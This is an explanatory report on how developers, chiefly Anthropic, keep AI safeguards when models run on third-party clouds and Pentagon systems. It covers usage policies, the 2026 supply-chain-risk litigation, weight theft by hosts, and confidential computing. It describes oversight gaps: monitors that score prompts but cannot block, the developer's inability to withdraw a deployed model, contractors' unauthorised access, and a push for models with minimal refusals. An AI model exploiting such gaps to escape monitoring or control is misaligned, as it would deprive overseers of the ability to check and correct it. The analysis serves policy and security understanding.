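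The storage rule for Fable better shows how Anthropic handles commercial pressure on the clouds. Mowshowitz lists the model's data-retention problems among the reasons Anthropic struggled in the third quarter. If he is right, Anthropic accepted a real commercial cost for a safety measure before it exempted some business customers. Anthropic would probably respond to a newly discovered weakness in a similar way, by tightening the filter and restricting the riskiest uses while still selling to customers it trusted. It would likely withdraw the model completely only if those measures failed or the host could not apply them quickly enough.

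## Usage restrictions in military and intelligence clouds

Armed forces and intelligence agencies are more likely than other customers to want to use models in ways that a usage policy forbids, and they often run them on systems that the developer's staff cannot access. In 2023 the Pentagon reportedly tested OpenAI's models through Microsoft while OpenAI's policy banned military use. The companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon did agree to Anthropic's limits, but Anthropic could not check whether anyone followed them. When Anthropic refused to drop two of those limits in 2026, the Pentagon excluded Claude from its systems, and a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion.

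### OpenAI's ban and Microsoft's terms

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned using its models for "military and warfare". The Intercept (2024) reported that Microsoft began selling GPT-4 to defence customers in June 2023. For about seven months, an American military agency could therefore buy from Microsoft a model that OpenAI's policy barred it from using.

The Pentagon apparently experimented in 2023 with Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sold OpenAI's models. Gizmodo reported this in a summary of a WIRED article that relied on unnamed sources. The evidence that Microsoft offered the service is firmer, because a company spokesperson confirmed that it became available to the US government that year and was subject to Microsoft's terms of service.

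The Pentagon's agreement was with Microsoft, as is the case for customers who use GPT models in Foundry today. On that view, OpenAI's ban on military use did not bind the Pentagon by contract, so the Pentagon broke no promise to OpenAI. But anyone who read OpenAI's policy in 2023 would have wrongly concluded that the military could not use GPT-4.

OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024 but kept a narrower rule about weapons. Two experts who spoke to The Intercept (2024) pointed to OpenAI's close partnership with Microsoft, a major defence contractor that resells OpenAI's software. Fortune (2024) reported that in August 2024 Microsoft partnered with Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments, to offer defence and intelligence agencies services built on GPT-4 in classified settings. US Africa Command bought Azure services that included OpenAI's tools,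 saying no other cloud could meet its needs.

Outsiders can't easily count the deals in which developers supply models to the military through a cloud host. Fortune noted that OpenAI's part in a military contract may be hard to see when another firm is the main contractor. The same is true of any developer that works through a host.

### What changes in a classified cloud

A classified cloud runs on computers that only people with security clearance may use, usually with no link to the public internet. Agreements about models in these clouds are normally secret, but Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon made one arrangement public. The main source is an August ruling by the federal court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

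Much of the court's evidence came from Anthropic, which wanted to show that it had little control over Claude once the Pentagon had the model. But the government did not rebut that evidence and backed away from its earlier claim that Anthropic had a back door.

From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The table compares Claude Gov with the commercial version.

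| | Commercial Claude on Anthropic's own service | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read prompts | Anthropic | Not Anthropic |
| Live safeguards | Detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene | Record a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene; Anthropic cannot see the scores |
| How a new version arrives | Anthropic releases it | Cloud providers and the Pentagon test it before approving it |
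| Who can shut the model down | Anthropic | Not Anthropic |
| Usage policy | The standard policy | A looser policy, which Anthropic can enforce only by contract |

Suppose an analyst used Claude Gov to combine the phone-location records of a million Americans, in breach of a ban on mass surveillance. The model might refuse if its training led it to. If it complied, the monitoring software would record a risk score that Anthropic could not see, but could not block the answer. Anthropic would find out only if a contractor, an official or a journalist revealed the breach. It could then complain to the partner that had agreed to the policy, or decline to supply the next version, but the copy already on the Pentagon's system would keep working.

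Repairs are slow for similar reasons. Anthropic cannot patch a deployed Claude model as it would ordinary software, so it has to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon then tests. Anthropic can write a new classifier much faster, but a classifier does not help on a system where the safeguards cannot block anything.

Anthropic also cannot withdraw a model from a Pentagon system on its own. It would need the customer or the customer's contractor to turn the model off, and the customer might be the party Anthropic wanted to stop. By contrast, Anthropic only had to ask AWS to withdraw Fable 5 from Bedrock.

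Some of these gaps matter less for soldiers and analysts than for the public, because the government has already vetted the users and anonymous criminals can't sign up. A filter meant to stop amateurs from building bombs adds little when the users work for a state that has nuclear weapons. The remaining danger is that the customer itself will misuse the model, and only the usage policy addresses that.

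Refusals that Anthropic has trained into a model remain when a third-party cloud serves it. In September 2026, the D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* found that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". In one known case, in 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the partners that supplied the model to fix this, so even a trained refusal can be open to negotiation after a customer complains.

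### Anthropic's exceptions for governments

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The model reached the Pentagon through a partnership with Palantir, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic directs agencies to Amazon Bedrock for sensitive but unclassified work, and in June 2025 the government authorised Claude at the FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 security levels.

Anthropic loosened its usage policy for military and intelligence customers. By January 2026, the version that the Pentagon's platform partners had agreed to allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Its two remaining prohibitions, both in the military policy from the start, covered mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person's decision.

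Anthropic's limits therefore passed the contract test, which OpenAI's ban had failed in 2023, but they failed the operation test. The California court called the policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce technologically.

The Pentagon did not at first see these limits as a danger. While they were in force, it granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

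A military operation in January 2026 showed how awkward it is to enforce a usage policy through a partner. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote that an executive's questions to a contractor had raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

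Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use. The California court could not tell from the record whether the executive had asked about Claude's reliability, the ethics of the operation or something else. Michael did not identify any step Anthropic had taken to stop it.

A developer that can't see the traffic has to ask its partner how the model is being used. In this case, the Pentagon treated the question as a reason for distrust. Any developer in the same position will now know that it could lose the customer by making a routine enquiry about compliance.

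### The argument over "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every department contract to buy AI.

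The Pentagon mainly argued that military decisions belong to elected leaders and the officers under them, who answer to the law, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives in February that he had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns.

It also argued that commanders need to know in advance that a tool will work. Michael described a December 2025 meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but Michael took it as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. An officer would understandably not want to call a software company for an exception during a battle.

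Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also said the department had "no interest" in the forbidden uses: mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

Amodei publicly agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At the appeals court hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could choose not to buy the model if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

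Anthropic gave a technical reason for the weapons limit, saying it believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. That is different from disapproving of the use itself, although Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would contradict its values.

Anthropic argued that surveillance law had fallen behind AI, which makes it possible to use information about Americans in ways lawmakers never considered. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records, shopping histories and social media posts. Ten years ago, it would have needed thousands of analysts to turn them into a profile of every resident of a city, but a model could do it in days. Anthropic might still call the result mass surveillance, even if each step were lawful.

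This example also shows why Parnell's assurance did not settle the dispute. If the law already forbade everything that Anthropic wanted to forbid, the limit would change nothing for either side. The limit has an effect only where the two sides would disagree about what counts as mass surveillance, and neither wanted the other to decide those cases.

The Pentagon's technical case was weaker. In a four-page memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the model might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. Evidence in the California case contradicted this by showing that Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model and that the model does not change by itself. The concern about a future version is more serious, and the appeals court later relied on it.

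### The designation and the cloud hosts

On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out.

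Hegseth went further in a post that afternoon, announcing that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, so the post, read literally, would have forced them to choose between their military contracts and Claude.

The formal designation, dated March 3, was much narrower. It excluded Anthropic from supplying products or services for the Pentagon's national security systems. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that the government had never applied such a label to an American company before. Within days the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days and to write the restriction into contracts with defence companies.

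Federal customers quickly lost access to Claude. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its shared AI platform. The personnel office blocked access for its staff. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended its government version of Claude, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems by the end of the week. In each case the customer or a government platform ended access, so these events provide little evidence of what a developer or a commercial host can do.

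The cloud hosts kept selling Claude to everyone else, and all three large clouds added Fable 5 three months after Hegseth's post. By then they had legal protection, because the California court had issued a preliminary injunction against one of the two designations on March 26, according to Anthropic's brief to the appeals court (Anthropic, 2026). The other designation remained in force, and MeriTalk reported in April that it barred contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

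A defence company with a Bedrock account could therefore use Claude to write software for an airline but not for the Pentagon. The company is responsible for keeping those jobs apart. AWS can see which account sends a request, but it would not normally know which contract the work is for.

The government was also inconsistent. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". In April, according to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model.

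### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. One is section 3252 of the military code, which dates from 2010. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit can review decisions made under it.

On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found that the evidence suggested the government wanted to make a public example of a critic. She cited the friendly emails, the work on Mythos and the government's threat to declare Anthropic essential to national security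 a few days before declaring it a danger. She held that the designation was unlawful retaliation for speech and that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond beforehand.

The judge objected to the penalties the Pentagon had imposed on Anthropic. She did not rule that the Pentagon had to accept Anthropic's terms, and it remained free to choose its AI supplier.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled the opposite way, 2–1, under the 2018 law. That law covers, among other things, the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, gave those words their broadest ordinary meanings. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), he read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow something.

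On that reading, Anthropic's good intentions were irrelevant. The restrictions it builds into Claude sometimes stop the model from doing what a government user asks, and the Pentagon could not be sure which tasks they would stop next. The majority did not need to find that Anthropic had a back door. When Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", the court replied that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

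Both courts could be right about Anthropic's influence, because it has none over the copy of Claude that the Pentagon is already running but a great deal over the copy that the Pentagon will want next year. A developer that has handed a model to a classified cloud can still apply its safety commitments to the next version, by deciding what that version will refuse or by not supplying it.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In the statute, "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She argued that it should have a similar meaning and so cover subversive acts by deception. Anthropic had told the Pentagon openly what it would not allow. Henderson's reading seems more natural for a law about supply chain security, though the majority can fairly point out that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary"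 in 2010.

| | Northern District of California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, from 2010 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Anthropic's influence over Claude | No access to a deployed model | Shapes each new version through training |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against a critic | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
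| Chance to respond | The government should have given one beforehand | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252. But the difference between the statutes explains only part of the courts' disagreement. They also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted and how much process Anthropic was due, which are constitutional questions about largely the same events.

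Neither ruling is likely to be final. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the California decision. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument in the petition that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not acted on the petition by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, based on three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

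### What the appeals ruling does to safety commitments

If the D.C. Circuit's decision stands, a developer takes a legal risk by enforcing its own rules on a government cloud. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, quotes Henderson's warning that, under the majority's reading, a contractor poses a risk if it is "willing and able" to enforce contractual restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

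The same reasoning could extend to safeguards outside this dispute. The majority's description of how Anthropic restricts Claude included the training that stops the model from helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The Pentagon had not complained about that training. But if the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", a trained refusal to help with biological weapons is as much a manipulation of the product as a refusal to help with surveillance, and a future Secretary could object to it.

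The Secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the majority was lenient on the second requirement, accepting that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining each contractor's use of Claude. The law also governs only what the government and its contractors buy, so it gives the Pentagon no power over the safeguards on commercial Bedrock.

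The financial pressure is still considerable. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, calling this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company." Anthropic could bear the loss, but a smaller developer might drop its usage restrictions when first asked.

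Anthropic's conduct is also some evidence that a developer will hold to a usage restriction even when that means losing a customer. It gave up most of its restrictions in the negotiations, kept two, and lost the customer over them. It acted on what the contract said, since it had no evidence that anyone had used Claude for either purpose. It is unclear whether it would have detected such a use.

### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

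OpenAI accepted the "all lawful uses" clause that Anthropic refused. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reported that the Pentagon would offer ChatGPT on GenAI.mil under those terms, which meant OpenAI could not restrict the military's use on moral or technical grounds.

In late February, as Anthropic's talks collapsed, OpenAI was negotiating a wider agreement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Pentagon would respect limits that Fortune described as essentially the same as Anthropic's. If so, it is puzzling that the Pentagon accepted these limits from OpenAI just after punishing Anthropic for requesting them. One official told Fortune that Amodei had offended the department's leaders, including with blog posts. That account fits the California court's finding of retaliation.

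The limits may also have differed in form. A contract can record that the Pentagon will not conduct mass surveillance because the law forbids it. Such a contract adds no restriction beyond the law, so it would not prevent a new kind of data analysis that the Pentagon's lawyers decided was lawful. Anthropic wanted a limit that would hold even then. How close OpenAI's terms come to this depends on their exact wording, and a phrase such as "essentially the same" is too vague to show this.

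OpenAI argued that its arrangement was safer than Anthropic's. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, the company contrasted itself with developers that rely on usage policies. It said it kept control over safety through how it deployed its tools, backed by strong contract terms and security-cleared staff who would work alongside government personnel.

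That criticism of Anthropic's approach was fair, since Anthropic could neither see nor stop a breach. Cleared staff could close much of the gap if they can see what users ask and act on it, but they add little if they only help officials use the product. OpenAI does not specify in its summary which of these they do, or what happens when they object to a use the Pentagon considers lawful. Amodei dismissed the promised safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his employees, but he was writing about a competitor that had just taken Anthropic's customer.

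OpenAI's claim also fits poorly with the D.C. Circuit's reasoning. A developer whose own staff run safeguards on a military system has more power to interfere with the model than Anthropic had. The Pentagon still signed with OpenAI, so it seems to have cared less about a supplier's technical control than about whether the supplier would accept its terms. OpenAI said it disagreed with Anthropic's designation and hoped other developers would consider a similar deal.

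Google faces the same demand, because Hegseth's January order covers all of the department's AI purchasing contracts. Google could run safeguards on Gemini in its own cloud without another company's help. If Gemini ran in a customer's data centre with no internet connection, Google would probably see no more of the traffic than Anthropic saw of Claude Gov's, and its limits on use would again depend on the contract and the model's training.

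The Pentagon has sought changes to that training as well. In September, The Intercept (2026) described a contract document, obtained through a public records lawsuit, that called for OpenAI models with minimal refusals. The document does not specify which requests the models should stop refusing. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, but a military version might not. If OpenAI removes a refusal before it delivers the weights, the host's filters and contracts will not restore it.

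## The dispute over security at partners' data centres

A developer that delivers a model to a host has to trust the host to protect the model weights, because a thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, argued there in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that Anthropic had promised more protection than it could provide on machines owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Two Anthropic employees disagreed, and much of the argument was about whether "insider" in Anthropic's policy can include another company's staff.

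### Habryka's argument

The promise was in the ASL-3 Security Standard, the half of ASL-3 that deals with theft of the weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal them. It listed the groups it had in mind, and one of them was corporate espionage teams. Habryka reasoned as follows:

1. The policy makes no exception for espionage teams at the companies that host Claude.
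2. Customers can use ASL-3 Claude models in many AWS and Google Cloud regions, so copies of the weights must be in many ordinary data centres.
3. If a senior executive at a host approved a theft, the host's team would have physical access to the machines, and Anthropic would have little independent means of checking what happened there.
4. A competent team with that access could probably succeed.
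5. Anthropic was therefore not highly protected against a group that its policy covered.

Habryka published this argument in November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced that Claude would also run in Microsoft's data centres. He had sent Anthropic a version of it a month or two earlier. He believed Microsoft's security was worse than Amazon's or Google's, but said he was not confident of this.

He thought a host was unlikely to steal the weights. He estimated about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year, and he did not regard Anthropic's choice as especially reckless. He mainly wanted to know whether Anthropic's policy meant anything.

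The argument also applies to customers who buy directly from Anthropic, because its own service may run on machines rented from the same three companies.

### The replies from Anthropic

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments and that "cloud environments are no different". He wrote that it had made no exceptions, but that he could not discuss specific partnerships.

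Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights even with an executive's support. He agreed that, if so, Anthropic was keeping its promise. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 amendment to the policy, which excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the concern. Clinton also commented off the record.

Holden Karnofsky, who works on Anthropic's scaling policy, also said publicly that the amendment put theft by a host out of scope, and that this was separate from Clinton's point about security at cloud partners. He doubted that the hosts had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft unless AI became far more capable. Habryka replied that large companies sometimes take such risks, citing Volkswagen's emissions fraud.

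The two employees' answers are compatible. Anthropic could apply every ASL-3 control on AWS to keep out criminals and activists without having promised to stop attackers among AWS's own people. But someone who read only Clinton's comment would probably have assumed that the promise covered those attackers too.

### What the amendment changed

The amendment took effect on May 14, 2025, the same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic calls the change "a minor revision" on its policy updates page.

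"Sophisticated" refers to a person's access, not their skill. A sophisticated insider has "persistent access or can request time-limited access to systems that process model weights". Anthropic still promised robust controls against basic insiders, who have no such access and cannot request it.

Anthropic explained the change by saying that its weapons scenarios involve large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak is more likely to make possible than a theft. It reasoned that the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model therefore did not change the risk much.

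This reasoning could also exempt the hosts, since a company that stole Claude to improve its own models would have no reason to share it with terrorists. Karnofsky similarly argued that theft by a host would not much increase the risks he was worried about. But the same is true of most corporate espionage, which the policy explicitly covered.

### Whether a host's staff can be insiders

The wording of version 2.2 supports Habryka's position. Its definition of insider risk is in a footnote to the words "internal employees", and the explanation of the amendment also refers to employees. The same standard had a separate clause for partners, on third-party environments. If the amendment did exempt the hosts, it was hardly minor, because the list of attackers would no longer include three of the companies best placed to take the weights, and the amendment did not name them.

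Usage of "insider" varies elsewhere. Karnofsky cited a page from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which defines an insider by authorised access, not by employer. Another participant searched a report on securing model weights by RAND, a research organisation, and found that it almost always used "insider" for employees. Anthropic's policy names that report as guidance to follow where appropriate. Habryka wrote that he had discussed the question with roughly 5 to 15 people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and was confident that Karnofsky's reading was unusual. Answers from Claude and Google's Gemini also supported Habryka's view. Habryka chose whom to ask and how, so this was not a neutral survey.

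Anthropic's 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections gives Karnofsky some support. In it, Anthropic required partners to have "insider threat protections", which implies that a partner's staff can be insiders of some kind. But such protections are normally designed to catch a rogue employee, and would do little against a theft that the company itself ordered, which was the case Habryka described.

Karnofsky relied on the insider exclusion, but another exclusion might have served Anthropic better. The policy also excluded about ten non-state groups with "state-level resourcing or backing" that could develop novel attacks, and the three hosts plausibly have such resources. Habryka answered that a host would not need a novel attack, and that a list including Amazon and Google would be hard to keep to about ten. The second point is more persuasive than the first, which is weak because the policy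 excluded these groups for their capabilities, whatever method they used.

### How many people the exclusion covers

After hearing from both employees, Habryka understood Anthropic to count hosts' employees as insiders and hosts' executives as sophisticated insiders. He called this an "extreme stretch" of the word "insider" but "not wholly inconsistent". He suggested remedies in order of preference: an explicit exception for major computing providers, a different word for the people Anthropic wanted to exclude, or at least a clear definition.

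The number of people excluded depends heavily on which reading is used. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and the people he had asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he did not think thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights, and that probably more people met the definition inside Anthropic than outside it. Neither showed how he had reached his estimate.

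Habryka and Karnofsky were also counting different groups of people. Habryka's estimate included people such as a technician who replaces failed parts in a building where Claude runs, while Karnofsky's did not. Such a technician has access to systems that process the weights, which is the test in the footnote, but no permission to access the weights themselves.

Karnofsky then said that by "sophisticated insiders" he had meant people with authorised access to the weights. He had asked colleagues why the footnote referred to "systems" instead, but was still not sure. The table shows whom Anthropic's promise excludes under each reading.

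| Person | Only Anthropic's staff are insiders (Habryka) | Hosts' staff with access to the machines are sophisticated insiders | Hosts' staff authorised to access the weights are sophisticated insiders (Karnofsky) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineer with authorised access to the weights | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Host's engineer with authorised access to the weights | Covered | Excluded | Excluded |
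| Host's technician with access only to the machines | Covered | Excluded | Covered |
| Host's espionage team without authorised access to the weights | Covered | Excluded if it can get access to the machines | Covered |

Karnofsky's clarification resolved most of the disagreement about the text. He and Habryka both read it as a promise that Anthropic would be highly protected against nearly everyone who works in a host's data centres. Habryka wrote that this made his original post "very relevant again", because his case no longer depended on the meaning of "insider".

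The remaining question was factual. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic met the standard, even against partners' employees with physical access to the machines. He added that the decision was not his and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic met the standard. He still counted hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, with both opportunity and motive whom the policy excluded. The exchange ended without either side producing evidence that an outsider could check.

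Habryka had the better case about the commitment's wording, but his "probably" was too strong on compliance because it depended on his own judgement of how secure the hosts' machines were against the hosts themselves. Karnofsky gave no better public evidence for his impression, although he had colleagues who knew the details.

### What replaced the standard

Karnofsky said he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify or revise the passage. In version 2.2, Anthropic had also committed to try to clarify any unintentional ambiguity in its next update. The next version, 3.0, came out about three months after Habryka's post and replaced the whole standard. Karnofsky had told Habryka that including so much specific detail was probably a mistake, and Anthropic later gave a similar reason for dropping its lists of controls.

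Anthropic does not define "insider" in the main text of version 3.4, or say there whether a host counts as a possible thief. It promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, including "a number of noteworthy security controls" that it does not list there. For the most advanced systems, those that could automate AI research, it recommends that developers guard against "malicious employees and other insiders". The word "other" suggests that insiders need not be employees, as Karnofsky had argued.

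Anthropic also recommends security for those systems roughly at RAND's fourth level, which is meant to withstand most operations by the most capable hacking organisations. But it adds that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. No such regime exists yet, but if Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined one, a developer could follow the recommendation without protecting its weights from them.

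The Risk Reports required by the new policy have kept the old list of attackers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, reports that the ASL-3 protections are still designed to stop criminal groups, activists and corporate espionage, but not sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state attackers. According to the summary, Anthropic says that no frontier developer can yet stop attackers of the second kind. The summary does not mention whether the protections are meant to stop a host's staff.

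Anthropic acknowledged in the August report that the risk is growing as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security is, in the blog's paraphrase, at uneven stages of maturity. This statement supports Habryka's general point that the weights are only as secure as the providers' machines, but it does not identify a weak provider.

The August report also describes an incident in April 2026, when contractors at data-labelling companies that supplied Anthropic gained unauthorised access to several models, including Mythos Preview. They could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks before Anthropic found out, and Anthropic then ended the access within 90 minutes. The contractors did not obtain any weights, and the suppliers were not cloud hosts, but people outside Anthropic had misused access that came through a business partner.

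### What outsiders can rely on

By May 2025, Anthropic had several security certifications that required outside audits, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. Outside auditors had also reviewed the initial design of its ASL-3 controls, and Anthropic said they had suggested important improvements. These audits are evidence that Anthropic runs a serious security programme, but they were audits of Anthropic, and the company has not published any findings about how well Claude's weights are protected from a company that hosts them.

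Version 2.2 also required regular reviews of suppliers' security, even for less dangerous models. Anthropic should therefore have examined its hosts, but customers cannot see the results. ai.rud.is lists ten controls that Anthropic describes in its Risk Reports, including two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on where cloud accounts may store them. These controls are also hard to assess, because Anthropic redacted its caveats about six of them without indicating which. Two-person approval at Anthropic would not restrict AWS engineers on Bedrock unless AWS had an equivalent rule. Anthropic said in 2025 that partners must have "access approval controls", but did not say who checks them.

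Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could ask for an outside review that covers the redacted passages, but it had not done so when the August report came out, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Hosts also offer technical assurances. One participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that AWS designed its Nitro servers so that its staff cannot read customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka doubted that the protection would hold against someone with unlimited access to the hardware. Nitro is meant to protect AWS's customers from AWS staff, but AWS itself operates Claude on Bedrock, so some of its systems must be able to load and run the model.

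A technique called confidential computing is a closer match for the problem. Companies routinely encrypt weights in storage and while sending them between machines, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt them to run the model. With confidential computing, the weights stay encrypted in the machine's memory, and only a protected part of the hardware can decrypt them. The process works roughly like this:

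1. Anthropic sends the host an encrypted copy of the weights and keeps control of the key.
2. The host's machine produces a signed record of the hardware and software it is running, known as an attestation.
3. Anthropic's system checks the record against a list of approved software.
4. If they match, the system releases the key to the protected hardware, and the model can run without the host's staff seeing the weights.

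If the host changed the software, the check would fail and the key would not be released. Anthropic would no longer need to trust every administrator at the host, and an outside auditor could test the checks without seeing the weights.

Anthropic has published a paper on using this approach for AI models. Habryka noted that most of its recommendations were not standard practice in data centres, and took the paper as a sign that Anthropic's providers did not fully meet them. This inference is reasonable but not proof, since a company may recommend something its partners have already begun to adopt. Encryption during use is not among the controls Anthropic listed for partners in 2025, or among the ten in the blog's summary of the August report.

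Even full adoption would leave Anthropic relying on whoever makes the hardware. Amazon and Google design some of the chips that run Claude, so the company that signs the attestation may be the one Anthropic wants protection from. An independent review of the chip's design and of how the host manages its signing keys would reduce that problem.

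## How independent assessors have scored the frameworks

Several organisations grade AI developers on safety or transparency, but none of the main assessments tests whether a developer's safeguards run on another company's cloud. A developer could therefore score well even if a filter was missing on Amazon Bedrock. The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers distribution in the most detail, although it gives companies credit for disclosing their arrangements whether or not they are safe. Outside reviews of whether a company follows its own framework could come closer to checking safeguards on third-party clouds, but only if the hosts cooperate.

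### Scores for the text alone

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria are grouped into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and risk governance. On each criterion, a company scores between 0 per cent, if its framework does not mention the subject, and 100 per cent, for an exemplary commitment. Wording such as "we may consider" lowers the score.

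Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33, and the median was 18. A company that matched the best commitment among the twelve companies on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Low scores were to be expected, because the researchers were measuring a young industry against much older ones.

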